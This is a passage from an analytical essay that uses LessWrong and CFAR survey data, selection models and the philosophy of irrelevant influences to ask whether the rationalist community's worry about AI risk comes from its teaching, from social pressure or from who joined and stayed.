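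The rationalists' response to Covid-19 gave readers a better reason to trust them. Chivers writes that they spotted the danger well before the public and many scientists did. They were judging an unusual threat when most people were calm, so their success is more relevant to AI than an accurate summary of a textbook. But it was only one success, and forecasters could learn from a long history of epidemics, which they can't do with superhuman AI.

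A community can also make it easier to act on an odd idea. In the experiment with the smoke, people stayed in their seats because the others in the room did. They would presumably have left if they had been among friends who were all heading for the door, whether or not there was a fire. Yudkowsky wanted rationalists to support one another more. In 2009 he complained that the wider culture admires only heroic disagreement, and argued that a group that can't tolerate agreement isn't rational either. According to one account of CFAR's early strategy, it invited people with some mix of rationality, altruism and competence, partly in the hope that these qualities would spread among them. Opinions about AI could spread in the same way.

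Support of this kind first affects what people do, and can then affect what they believe. Someone who has changed careers and moved to Berkeley because of AI has a lot to lose by deciding that the danger is small. That can make her less willing to reconsider, even without pressure from her friends.

Agreement about AI can also become a mark of membership. One defender of CFAR's new focus argued that people plan better together when everyone knows the others are dedicated to AI safety. The defender also thought CFAR might encourage some people to take AI more seriously just by giving up its neutrality. That influence would come from the community, since the change of mission contained no new argument about AI. In a group that relies on everyone's dedication, a person with doubts is a nuisance and may learn to keep quiet.

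Yudkowsky mentions a similar danger in his 2015 preface. He had written scornfully about ideas he considered stupid, such as homeopathy, and had come to worry more about creating communities that mock unpopular views from outsiders. He thought his readers had mostly behaved well.

Outside the community, social pressure often discouraged concern about AI. The participant who was sceptical of MIRI also felt "super uncomfortable" about being associated with AI safety, because it had such a bad image among the participant's friends. In 2016, someone with friends inside and outside the community could lose standing with one group or the other whether or not they worried about AI. Any community effect therefore depends on whose good opinion a person cares about, and this may change when a newcomer moves into a shared house with other rationalists.

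### The defence of the teaching

Defenders of the training can accept most of this history and point out that nobody hid anything. Yudkowsky began one essay by describing LessWrong's "not-so-hidden agenda", and Salamon wrote that CFAR shouldn't do anything that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known." This is a good test for manipulation, and a course that still persuades people after announcing its purpose has partly passed it. But a course can be open about its purpose and still pass on its teachers' conclusion, as catechism classes do.

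Teachers choose examples from what they know and care about. If an epidemiologist teaches statistics, the course will be full of diseases, and nobody thinks less of the students' views on measles because of it. The choice of example matters more with AI, because experts disagree about its danger but not about the danger of measles.

The defenders' best point is that a student persuaded by an argument in a course has still been persuaded by an argument. A student who learns about evolution in a biology class adopts her teacher's conclusion, but she also has good reasons to believe it. A reader who worries about AI because of an argument in the Sequences may be in the same position, if the argument is sound. This defence applies to content effects. It gives much less support to the beliefs of someone who worries because her friends do, unless she has reason to think her friends are good judges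 of the question.

Yudkowsky gave his readers a way to test his own arguments. In "The Bottom Line" he describes a clever arguer whose client wants to sell a box. The arguer first writes down the conclusion that the box contains a diamond, then looks for points in its favour. Yudkowsky had likewise reached his conclusion about AI before he wrote the first of the Sequences, so a careful reader should ask what he might have left out. Opposing arguments were easy to find, since Hanson argued against him on the same blog and Karnofsky published his critique on LessWrong.

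If a thousand readers examined Yudkowsky's argument carefully and found no mistake in it, that would be some evidence that it is sound. But it wouldn't be a thousand separate reasons to worry about AI, because they all examined the same argument.

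## The view that people who already agreed joined and stayed

Some of those thousand readers may have agreed with Yudkowsky before they read him. People choose which blogs to read and whether to finish a million words of essays, so LessWrong could have attracted people who already found dangerous AI plausible and lost many of those who didn't.

The convert who once put dangerous AI in the same category as psychic powers says he changed his mind, so selection is unlikely to explain all of the concern about AI. But converts like him could be rare. Surveys of LessWrong's readers give some idea of who the others were.

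### How readers found the site

*2011 Survey Results* reports that only one of 1,090 respondents found LessWrong through a class at school. The table shows the main ways respondents found the site in that survey and in the next year's, which had 1,195 responses.

| How respondents arrived | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Had been reading since Overcoming Bias | 27.7% | 22.4% |
| Followed a link from another blog | 23.8% | 23.5% |
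| Came from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 18.0% | 22.1% |
| Heard about it from a friend | 11.1% | 12.4% |

In 2011, 134 people named the blog that had referred them, and most blogs had referred only one or two. Common Sense Atheism had referred the most, with 18 readers, followed by Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, with 11. A year later, the count for both was 20.

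People who arrived by these routes may have started with different views about AI. Someone who had followed Yudkowsky since Overcoming Bias might have come for his posts on AI, while a fan of the Harry Potter novel may have liked science without having any view about AI. If selection at entry explains most of the worry, the Harry Potter readers should have arrived less worried than the people from transhumanist circles. The published results don't make this comparison, but the survey's author released most of the raw answers from 2011, so someone could at least check whether the groups differed by the time they answered.

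### What they brought with them

LessWrong's readers were unusually technical. About a third of the 2011 survey respondents were computer scientists, 16% worked in the hard sciences and 3.9% worked in AI. In 2012, computing, mathematics, engineering and physics together accounted for about 61%. A few respondents may have taken up programming because of LessWrong, but most probably didn't. Such people would have had opinions about intelligent machines, or at least an interest in them, without reading a blog about cognitive bias.

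Their earlier interest in transhumanism is harder to establish. In 2011, 4.3% of respondents had signed up for cryonics, and more than half were considering it. Both figures must be far above those for the general public. But Yudkowsky had recommended cryonics to his readers, so some respondents may have got the idea from him.

The difference between men's and women's answers shows how much a group's make-up can affect its average opinion. In 2011, male respondents on average gave a 24.7% chance that someone now living would reach the age of 1,000, while women gave 9.2%. Since 89% of respondents were men, the overall average was about 24%, close to the men's. If LessWrong had attracted equal numbers of men and women with these same opinions, the average would have been about 17%. These figures are about life extension, and the gap between men and women on AI could be larger or smaller.

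Many readers probably also arrived with their opinion on religion already formed. In the 2011 survey, 909 people called themselves atheists, but only 425 came from non-religious families, so hundreds had given up a family religion. The survey doesn't show when, but people who found LessWrong through a blog called Common Sense Atheism had presumably started thinking about religion before they arrived. The final figures alone could make it look as if LessWrong had turned hundreds of people into atheists.

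In the 2011 survey, respondents who thought a catastrophe likely were also more likely to believe in aliens. The survey's author had found the same in 2009, and in 2012 he described a "scifi cluster" of beliefs that included aliens, cryonics, extreme life extension, the idea that people live in a simulation, and catastrophic risk. This is what one would expect if a taste for science fiction were a confound.

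One reader explained the link between aliens and extinction differently. If intelligent life is common but nobody has seen any sign of it spreading between the stars, something may usually destroy civilisations before they get that far. A person who reasoned this way would connect aliens with extinction whatever she had read as a child.

Asking people what they had believed beforehand would have been the simplest way to find out. After the 2011 survey, a reader proposed a question about which opinions people had changed after reading the Sequences, but the published results for 2012 contain no such question. Even the answers to that question would have relied on people's memories. The surveys therefore show that readers were the sort of people who might already have worried about AI, but not how many did.

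### Six times the sample and nearly the same answers

LessWrong's 2011 survey had more than six times as many respondents as its first survey, in 2009, so at least five in six of them can't have taken part in the first. Yet most of the results were within one or two percentage points of the earlier ones.

The survey's author found this intriguing and thought it supported treating the answers as "a direct line to prevailing rationalist opinion" rather than the views of one group that happened to be there in 2009. A commenter disagreed, writing that new readers were not at all independent of earlier ones, so "an initial bias could easily reproduce itself."

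The two were talking about different kinds of error. The average of a small sample can be off by chance, and having six times as many respondents reduces that error by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of six). So the author had good reason to think the 2009 results weren't a fluke. But a larger sample doesn't correct a bias in who takes part. If a blog attracts mostly programmers, six times as many of its readers will still be mostly programmers.

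The figures on how people arrived support the commenter. In 2011, about 46% of respondents had come from Overcoming Bias or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and another 11% had come through friends, many of whom were presumably readers themselves. A founder effect would persist this way as the group grew, with new members arriving through the founder's work or through people they knew.

Stable answers don't by themselves favour selection over the other two explanations. Newcomers should also end up agreeing with the veterans if they copy them, or if they learn to reason well and good reasoning leads people to the same conclusions. But both take time. If the essays converted people slowly, a rush of newcomers should have moved the averages toward the general public's opinions for a year or two. The averages barely moved, which suggests that newcomers either arrived with similar opinions or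 picked them up quickly.

This evidence is limited. Newcomers who complete a long survey probably feel at home on the site already, so the comparison probably misses those who found it strange and left. It also covers subjects as different as God and quantum physics, and the author didn't publish a separate comparison for fear of AI. Some answers did change. The median date people gave for the singularity went from 2067 to 2080, the percentage signed up for cryonics more than doubled, and the percentage of women tripled.

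### Who drops out of a long argument

Selection continues after people join. In his essay *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains how this could mislead them. His examples of uncommon claims are that AI safety research is the best use of the world's charitable money and talent, and that Sikhism is true.

A person who comes across such a claim first decides whether to hear the opening arguments. How strong those arguments seem to her depends on how strong they really are, plus a random error that is equally likely to make them seem stronger or weaker. She stays only if they seem strong enough, then explains her remaining objections and hears a second round of arguments in reply. After several rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, but the later arguments have reached only people who happened to like the earlier ones. Trammell argues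 that if someone picked people at random and made them hear every argument, most might remain unpersuaded.

Suppose an argument has ten steps, and 80% of the people who reach any step accept it. Of 1,000 people who start, 200 leave at the first step, 160 at the second and 128 at the third. Only 134 hear the tenth step, and 107 of them accept it. The believers can truthfully report that 80% of the people who heard the whole argument were convinced, although 89% of those who started were not.

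The believers can also answer each sceptic by pointing out that four out of five people who considered the step she rejected accepted it. Each objection will then look like an odd personal mistake, even though nearly everyone who heard the argument rejected some part of it.

Most readers of a correct but difficult proof also drop out before the end. Differences in ability could make the problem worse, because in some subjects a few people can see things years before anyone else. A small group with a strange opinion may then be the only people able to follow a sound argument, or the few whom a bad one happened to convince, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

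The number of readers who gave up on the case for AI risk would be more informative than the opinions of those who finished it, because a strong argument should lose fewer readers at each step than a weak one. But LessWrong has no record of how many gave up, at which point, or why. A count of dropouts also would not distinguish readers who were bored by the writing from those who had found a mistake.

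An off-putting beginning can protect a group from later criticism. One reader of Trammell's essay compared this to email fraud, in which sceptical people ignore an obviously fake message and the swindler spends his time only on those likely to pay. Similarly, an author who is rude or makes weak arguments early on will lose the readers best able to refute the rest, and may then conclude that nobody can answer him. The reader added that this can happen whatever the group's members intend. It may apply to Yudkowsky, who later regretted the scorn in his essays, since critics who disliked his tone had a reason to stop reading before they got to AI.

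People can give up on an argument without leaving the community, though. LessWrong offered plenty to people with no interest in AI, such as advice on habits, local meetups and arguments about quantum physics. One data scientist in Finland joined an effective altruism group in 2018 to see her university friends. The next year she tried to read Bostrom's book on the danger of AI, but found it boring and gave up. She told the group that she would worry about military drones instead, and kept coming to the meetings. In Trammell's terms she had dropped out at the first step, but a survey of the group would still have included her. When people have more reasons to stay, their opinion of AI will have less effect on whether they do.

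Many people left LessWrong, or at least stopped answering its surveys. In 2012 the survey's author estimated that about 500 of his respondents had also taken part the year before, 400 had been around but had not taken part, and 300 were new. Another reader counted 1,390 people who had written at least ten comments on the site, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented. So roughly 800 active members had either left or skipped the survey. Nobody knows what they thought about AI. If they resembled the people who answered, doubters were not much more likely to leave than others, but if most of them were doubters, their absence could explain much of the agreement.

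### How large the effect could be

A calculation with invented numbers shows what selection could do alone. Suppose that 10,000 people come across the rationalist writings, that 2,000 of them already believe AI is dangerous, and that nobody ever changes their mind. At first, 30% of the believers and 5% of the other 8,000 stay. After that, 10% of the remaining believers and 30% of the remaining doubters leave each year.

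| | Believers | Others | Share who believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come across the writings | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Leave at once | 1,400 | 7,600 | 16% |
| Stay | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Still there after one year | 540 | 280 | 66% |
| Still there after two years | 486 | 196 | 71% |

Selection alone could make the writings appear to have persuaded people. A researcher would find that 60% of those who stayed believed, compared with about 16% of those who left. If a similar group arrived every year, a survey would find that 60% of newcomers believed, compared with 66% of those with a year's membership and 71% of those with two, which would look just like an effect of longer training.

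The odds that a person is a believer start at 1 to 4. Believers are six times as likely to stay as the others, so the odds among those who stay are 6 to 4, or 60%. Only the ratio between the two groups' rates of staying matters, so the share would also be 60% if 3% of believers and 0.5% of the others stayed. In each later year, 90% of believers and 70% of the others remain, which multiplies the odds by about 1.29.

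The result also depends on how common the belief was at the start. If only 1% of the people who came across the writings already believed, the same sixfold difference would produce a community in which about 6% did. To reach 60%, believers would have to be about 150 times as likely to stay as everyone else. A difference that large seems unlikely. In the late 2000s few people had heard a serious argument that AI might cause human extinction, so a defender of the selection explanation has to explain where the early believers came from.

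One answer is that people had already sorted themselves before they reached LessWrong. A programmer who followed links there from a transhumanist mailing list was much more likely to be worried about AI than a random member of the public. Among such programmers, the share who were worried might have been 20% or more.

Another answer is that newcomers only needed to be sympathetic. A reader in 2009 might have had no opinion about AI but have loved science fiction and distrusted official reassurance. This makes the numbers easier to explain, but such a reader still has to come to believe that AI is dangerous. If an essay by Yudkowsky convinces her, then its content has had an effect, and selection would explain why it persuaded her and not her neighbour. Selection alone is enough only if people already held the belief or would have come to hold it anyway.

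### Whether a belief's origin counts against it

Suppose that members of the trained group brought all of their worry with them, and that the same people would believe in the danger, for the same reasons, whether or not AI is dangerous. The believers would join and stay in either case, and the group would end up 60% convinced. Learning about the group's agreement should therefore leave an outsider's estimate of the chance of catastrophe unchanged, at 10% if that is where it started.

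Treating selection as evidence that AI is safe would be just as wrong, because who joined and stayed doesn't affect whether the arguments about AI are sound.

This view is more awkward for the members themselves. A woman who has worried about AI for ten years may realise that she was a science fiction fan long before she read any argument about it, and wonder whether that should make her less sure that the worry is justified.

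Philosophers have discussed similar cases. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, though they had all heard the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he apparently held his view because he had gone to Oxford.

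Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses Cohen's case to ask when someone in his position should lose confidence. She calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Almost every belief has such influences, so if they were always a reason for doubt, people could hardly believe anything. She also denies that a person with good evidence can ignore how she came by her belief and call her upbringing lucky. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

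Vavova imagines an experiment in which a volunteer watches a video, then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people and finds the evidence overwhelming. The researchers then email her to say that half of the volunteers saw hidden cues in the video that made them read the data a particular way, and that all of those people came out convinced. They can't tell her which half she was in. She can't settle the matter by looking at the data again, because a volunteer who had seen the cues would also find the evidence overwhelming.

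Vavova's general rule is that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. The mere possibility of a mistake is not enough. The volunteer has to worry because the email gives her reason to think there is about an even chance that she saw the cues.

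The science fiction fan should therefore set aside the arguments about AI and ask how reliable people like her are on such questions. She might find that enthusiasts have a poor record of predicting new technology, which would be an independent reason to lower her confidence. Or she might find only that she likes robots, which doesn't show that she is wrong about them. Cohen worried that he would have believed something else if he had studied elsewhere. But if selection explains the fan's belief, she would have held it even if she had never opened LessWrong, so she should examine whatever made her sympathetic in the first place.

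The original cause of a belief may also differ from the reasons that support it now. The philosopher Roger White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with a man who thinks his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains the man's belief and gives him a good reason to hold it. Similarly, a film may have given someone the idea that AI is dangerous when she was twelve, and an argument may be her reason for thinking so at thirty. She would still have to ask whether she would have accepted the argument if she had never seen the film.

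White doubts that a belief's origin raises any special problem. As Vavova describes his view, anything that should trouble Cohen comes from other sources, mainly the fact that intelligent, informed people disagree with him. On this view, a LessWrong reader worried about AI would have reason to be troubled that Hanson knows the arguments and isn't convinced, but the way she formed her own opinion would give her no further reason for doubt.

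Vavova replies that a belief can be open to doubt even when nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator brainwashed an entire country, its citizens would all agree, but any who found out what he had done would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. Members of a community that has lost its doubters may likewise hear very little disagreement. On White's view this could reassure them, but on Vavova's view they should also ask why they hear so little.

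Many people who worry about AI probably can't tell whether their early sympathies misled them. Yarandi (2023) calls situations like this gray cases, in which finding out where a belief came from makes a person uneasy but doesn't justify giving the belief up. In his view, she then has a reason to address the unease. A science fiction fan, for example, might read the best critic of her opinion she can find, or ask a friend who dislikes science fiction to go through the argument with her.

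### Whether the early sympathisers judged well

Defenders of the trained group reply that people who took dangerous AI seriously before they found LessWrong may have done so because they had good judgement, and that the site may have attracted them for the same reason. If so, self-selection would have brought together the people most worth listening to.

The community's agreement would be informative if people were more likely to be sympathetic to the concern when AI really was dangerous. Suppose that 20% of people would be sympathetic if AI were dangerous, but only 10% if it were not, and that sympathetic people were six times as likely as others to join and stay. The community would then be 60% convinced if AI were dangerous and 40% convinced if it were not, so finding 60% would be some evidence of danger. But all of that evidence would come from the share of sympathetic people in the larger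 group, and selection would make the agreement look more impressive without adding any evidence.

The defenders also need evidence of the sympathisers' good judgment that doesn't assume they were right about AI. Intelligence is one candidate. In 2011 survey respondents reported an average IQ of 140, which some people found ridiculous. The next year the survey's author compared several measures. An online test gave an average of about 126, while scores on American college entrance exams suggested over 140. He concluded that the true figure was in the 130s. Each measure covered only a minority of respondents, and people with high scores may have been keener to report them. But LessWrong's readers were probably a good deal cleverer than average.

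Clever people are often wrong about the future, and many had no interest in LessWrong. Its readers' scepticism about some exciting ideas is a better sign of judgement than their cleverness. In a 2011 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that a person frozen today would be revived and a 0% chance that anything supernatural exists. People who simply enjoyed strange ideas would presumably have given higher probabilities for both.

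Rationalists' early response to Covid-19 also counts in their favour, but it could reflect a low threshold for alarm rather than good judgement. People who take unusual warnings seriously will tend to respond early when a warning is right, but they will also worry about more false ones. Distinguishing the two explanations would require counting the false alarms as well.

The people who stayed away are not neutral either. Some of them dislike anything that sounds like science fiction and would have avoided LessWrong whether or not AI was dangerous. They have as much reason as the science fiction fans who joined to ask whether their tastes misled them.

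## What community surveys show about exposure and belief

If rationality training makes people worry about AI, people with more training should worry more. LessWrong's surveys provide a way to check this because they covered both respondents' opinions and their involvement with the site. In 2011, 89 respondents had never looked at the Sequences, 234 had only glanced at them, and 253 had read nearly all of them.

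### Attachment and worry in 2011

A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* compared more involved members with less involved ones. The survey had three measures of involvement: karma (points users earn when others upvote their writing), how much of the Sequences a person had read, and time in the community. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the others, so the commenter put all three on a common scale and averaged them. The analysis covered the 822 respondents who answered at least one probability question and wrote percentages, not decimals.

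The more attached members were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. They thought humanity had less chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster that killed more than 90% of people, and they expected the singularity sooner. The commenter made about two dozen comparisons, on subjects from religion to relationships. More than half showed differences that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so luck can't explain the general pattern.

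The commenter didn't report how large the differences were. With 822 people, a correlation of 0.09 would pass that test, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If answers varied about as much as they did the next year, a correlation that weak would mean that someone one standard deviation above average in attachment and someone one standard deviation below it would differ by roughly five percentage points in their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The real gap may have been much bigger.

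The result about AI itself is less rigorous because, for questions with several options, the commenter tested whether the answers differed overall, then judged by eye which options accounted for the difference.

Early arrival is unlikely to explain all of the extra worry about AI among the most attached members, because worry also went with reading and karma. Many early readers came from transhumanist circles, so the commenter tested this explanation by dropping time in the community from the score. Every relationship held except the one with politics. Long-standing members were more often libertarian, which looks like a founder effect. The commenter guessed that this was probably because LessWrong had grown out of Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog.

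But people choose how much to read. The more attached members also reported higher IQs, and a blog is unlikely to have made anyone noticeably more intelligent. Either more intelligent people read more, earned more karma or stayed longer, or attached members exaggerated their scores more. If involvement depended on intelligence, it could also have depended on sympathy for Yudkowsky's view of AI, since readers who found his essays on AI absurd had a reason to stop reading.

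The most attached members gave lower probabilities than other members both to intelligent aliens and to cryonics working. This makes a taste for science fiction a less likely confound, because if it made people both read more and worry more about AI, those members should have given higher probabilities. Science fiction could still explain who came to LessWrong.

### How many members put AI first

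Most members didn't name AI as the greatest danger. In 2011, 16.5% chose AI and 17.8% chose an engineered pandemic. In 2012, AI fell to third place with 13.5%, behind engineered pandemics (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%).

By 2011 Yudkowsky had been blogging for about five years, yet only 16.5% of respondents named AI, his top priority. This could reflect failed teaching or readers' independence of mind, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar people who had never read LessWrong would have answered. If only 2% of programmers elsewhere would have named AI, then the teaching or the selection of readers had a large effect, whereas if 15% would have, neither had much effect.

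The low share counts against the idea that everyone on LessWrong absorbed the founder's opinion. One respondent in 2012 described the site as "Social skills philosophy and AI theorists on the same site, not noticing each other." Another reader was surprised that engineered and natural pandemics together had drawn almost a third of the answers, and wondered whether the site was discussing the wrong risks. Members evidently did not just choose the risk that LessWrong discussed most.

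Even so, the question was a poor measure of AI-risk belief. In 2012, respondents named the disaster they thought most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Someone certain that AI would kill everyone in 2150 would have had to name something else. In 2011, half of those who gave a date for the singularity had put it in 2080 or later, and a quarter in 2150 or later.

The deadline also complicates the result about attachment. Members who were more attached expected the singularity sooner, which could have led them to name AI more often even if they thought it would be no more dangerous once it arrived than other members did.

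The number of deaths matters too. A commenter on the 2012 results pointed out that humanity might recover from a disaster that killed 95% of people, but a disaster that killed far fewer could permanently limit its future. A respondent might therefore name a pandemic as the most likely way for billions to die and still think AI is the most likely cause of extinction.

### Many worlds, cryonics and other checks

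A negative control is a belief that better reasoning shouldn't change. If it still varies with exposure, something other than better reasoning is affecting it and may also be affecting beliefs about AI.

One candidate is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Physicists disagree about it, but Yudkowsky argued for it at length in the Sequences. In 2011, the more attached members gave it a higher probability, and in 2012 belief in it again rose with time in the community.

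The 2012 survey also tested whether knowing physics made a difference. The 175 respondents who said they could solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gave many worlds an average 54.3% chance of being true, compared with 51.3% among those who couldn't. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 26% of the time (p = 0.26).

So belief in many worlds correlated with membership, but no one detected a correlation with competence in the subject. Members may simply have trusted Yudkowsky about physics, and if so, they may have trusted him about AI too.

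This comparison has two weaknesses. Given how much the answers varied, the true gap between those who could solve the equation and those who couldn't might be as large as eight points, and the difference that membership made wasn't reported, so it could have been smaller than that. Being able to solve the equation also doesn't show which interpretation is right. Yudkowsky argued for many worlds from general principles of reasoning, such as preferring simpler theories, so a supporter of the skill explanation could say that members believed it because they had learned to apply those principles. In that case many worlds can't serve as a negative control, because people would disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about AI.

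In the 2011 LessWrong survey, members who were more attached to the community were more likely to prefer polyamory (having several partners with everyone's consent) or to have no preference. The example of friends seems a likelier influence than learning to weigh evidence, though such learning might lead someone to question monogamy. People who were already unconventional may also have felt more at home on LessWrong.

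Global warming provides the opposite check. The evidence for it is strong, so better reasoning should make people more confident of it. The more attached members did give it a higher probability. The Sequences didn't teach climate science, so this fits a skill effect better than a content effect. But intelligence could also explain it, since these members reported higher IQs.

Views on cryonics are evidence against the idea that members just copied the community's opinions. Yudkowsky recommended cryonics and the community was unusually favourable to it, yet in 2011 members more attached to the community gave it a lower chance of working. They were less likely than others to put the chance above 50%, though no more likely to put it below 10%. But they were more likely to have signed up or to be considering it.

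One reader said he would have expected this combination least of the four possible. Others suggested that people who spend longer on LessWrong learn more about what the technology can do, or become more willing to take long shots. Some wondered whether worry about catastrophe was responsible, since a frozen body won't survive the collapse of civilisation. But the commenter who had done the analysis found no correlation between people's estimates for cryonics and for catastrophe.

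Members were more willing to sign up, as Yudkowsky recommended, but less confident that it would work. If they had copied his enthusiasm, their confidence should have gone up too.

But the cryonics result may not be reliable. The survey's author also found that veterans were more sceptical in 2011, and warned that this could be a fluke. In 2012 he found no relationship between time in the community and estimates for cryonics. His list of beliefs that did vary with time in the community included belief in God and in aliens, but didn't mention AI or catastrophe.

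### From 2013 to 2025

LessWrong's surveys grew to 3,083 responses in 2016 and then nearly stopped, with about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020. A new organiser collected 186 in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024.

These later surveys are weaker evidence about AI-risk belief than the early ones. The 2023 survey asked only about catastrophe from any cause, not which catastrophe was most likely. The question's heading referred to the risk of a catastrophe, while its text asked for the chance of avoiding one. The average answer was 57.6%, but nobody can tell how many respondents were giving the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The organiser fixed the question in 2024.

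| | 2011 | 2012 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,090 | 1,195 | 558 | 279 |
| Work or study in AI | 3.9% | 3.3% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Have read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 23.2% | 24.9% | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| Median chance of a catastrophe killing over 90% of people by 2100 | 20% | 20% | Unclear | 30% |

Between the 2012 and 2024 surveys, respondents' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 20% to 30%, and the share who had read the Sequences also rose. This doesn't establish that reading the Sequences caused the worry, because the respondents changed in other ways too. The share who worked in or studied AI more than quadrupled. The 2024 survey also had less than a quarter as many responses, and the organiser suspected that the people who still answered were disproportionately devoted to LessWrong.

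Predictions about AI changed even more. The median date given for the singularity was 2080 in the 2011 survey and 2040 in the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Most of the change happened between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the median date in 2022 was earlier than the 25th-percentile date in 2016. The organiser thought the change made sense because AI had improved much faster in the years before 2023 than in those before 2016.

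People who had never visited LessWrong also saw AI improve. Without survey answers from similar outsiders in the same years, nobody can tell how much of a rise in worry about AI came from rationality training.

Comparisons within a single year avoid some of this, because everyone answering in 2024 had seen the same progress. But people still choose how much to read, and those who read more may already have differed from the rest. Some groups are also too small to compare reliably. Only 18 respondents in 2024 had attended a full workshop of the kind CFAR runs, and a percentage based on 18 people can easily be wrong by 20 points.

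Exposure to LessWrong has also changed in meaning, because a newcomer in 2023 met far more discussion of AI than one in 2009, when Yudkowsky had temporarily banned the subject. Anyone who found it tiresome had more reason to leave in 2023. When respondents to that year's survey were asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become extremely heavy in AI content over the previous three years, the average answer was 6.7 out of 10. AI content was a common answer for both the best and the worst thing about LessWrong. In 2024, 24% of those who answered considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, which works on making AI pursue the goals people intend, and 47% said they weren't.

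Matching individuals' answers across surveys would show whether a person's estimate of catastrophe rose as she read more of the Sequences. Comparing her with herself would rule out differences due to stable traits, such as a taste for science fiction. The surveys have included an optional identifying phrase, which the organiser kept to compare some people's answers across years and see whether they became more rational. In 2024, 140 respondents said they had taken an earlier survey. But AI also improved while people were reading, which could itself have raised their estimates, and the organiser had access to only about half of the past datasets.

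The next survey, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), stayed open into January 2026. Its organiser dropped the previous year's questions about using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the survey had grown too long. The organiser also invited people who considered themselves only close to the rationalist community, saying they would make "a fantastic active control group." They would be a better comparison than the general public because they share many of the community's interests. But they may have chosen to stay at its edge because they disagree with it about AI.

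### People closer to the work

The results of surveys of effective altruists, whose movement overlaps heavily with the rationalists, can depend a lot on whom researchers ask. In one survey, which sampled people active in more than ten causes, respondents generally considered AI risk less promising to work on than global health or animal welfare. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* disputed this, using data from the larger EA Survey. In that data, AI risk and biosecurity were the highest priorities among more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations and more than 800 who worked directly on the movement's causes.

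Those figures concern priorities, not probabilities, and people who already thought AI mattered most had more reason to look for such jobs.

The people most involved aren't always the most pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed before a summit, gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100. In 2024, LessWrong's respondents had given a median of 30% for a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. The two questions differ too much for a close comparison. Still, if worry rose steadily with exposure, one might expect people who had spent their careers on these dangers to give much higher numbers than LessWrong readers.

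Respondents may also slightly misreport their beliefs. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was puzzled that its estimates were higher than those from surveys of somewhat similar people. People with high estimates might have been more likely to take part. Another suggestion was that respondents gave higher numbers than they otherwise would have because they knew the survey's author put a high probability on AI risk.

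LessWrong's members know what Yudkowsky thinks about AI, and those who have read the most know it best. Those readers could therefore report more worry than they feel, although an anonymous survey gives them little reason to. If attached members had wanted to please him in 2011, they would presumably also have rated cryonics as more likely to work.

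## Whether the training changed how people reason

The skill explanation fails if the training doesn't improve people's reasoning. Researchers can test this without asking anyone about AI, but they need to estimate how well the trained people would have reasoned without the training.

### The first camps and their comparison groups

In 2011, the year before CFAR opened, 25 people attended a rationality "minicamp", a forerunner of its workshops. The organisers compared them with applicants who had passed the first round of screening but not the last. This was a better comparison than the general public, because those applicants had also wanted to come. But the organisers had admitted the 25 people they most wanted, so the screening could have caused any later difference between the groups. Younger applicants had fewer accomplishments to show and were less likely to get in, although the organisers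 thought they probably had more room to grow.

The organisers also noted which rejected applicants had come closest to getting in. These applicants should resemble the people who only just got in, so comparing the two groups would remove much of the problem. With only 25 places, though, there can't have been many people that close to the cutoff.

In summer 2012 CFAR decided some admissions at random, admitting 15 applicants and using 17 others as controls. It surveyed both groups about a year later. Income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen among those who attended. This is some evidence against very large benefits, but a trial of this size would miss most smaller ones. With groups this small, a simple comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation, which is the gap between an average person and someone who scores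 higher than 84% of people.

*2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015), a report for CFAR, mentions that participants in the 2012 trial scored higher on emotional stability and on self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to deal with problems. If the camp had no effect, each result would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But CFAR had asked many questions, and checking enough outcomes will turn up a few flukes. CFAR said it had expected mostly negative results and ran the trial to find out which ideas deserved a better test.

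Neither gain was in reasoning. CFAR had planned to measure reasoning too. Before the camps, it interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and scored how well they thought about them. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR did not repeat the interviews afterwards. The only randomised trial of its workshops therefore has no before-and-after comparison of reasoning, the measure most relevant to the skill explanation.

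CFAR was also slow to publish. Its website advertised its use of randomised trials, but a critic on LessWrong pointed out that it had published none, and CFAR agreed that it shouldn't make the claim. When the 2015 report appeared, a member of the control group in an earlier trial said that the missing results from that trial made the new ones harder to trust. CFAR replied that the earlier trial had been too small to show much, but that not writing it up had been a mistake.

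### One year after a workshop

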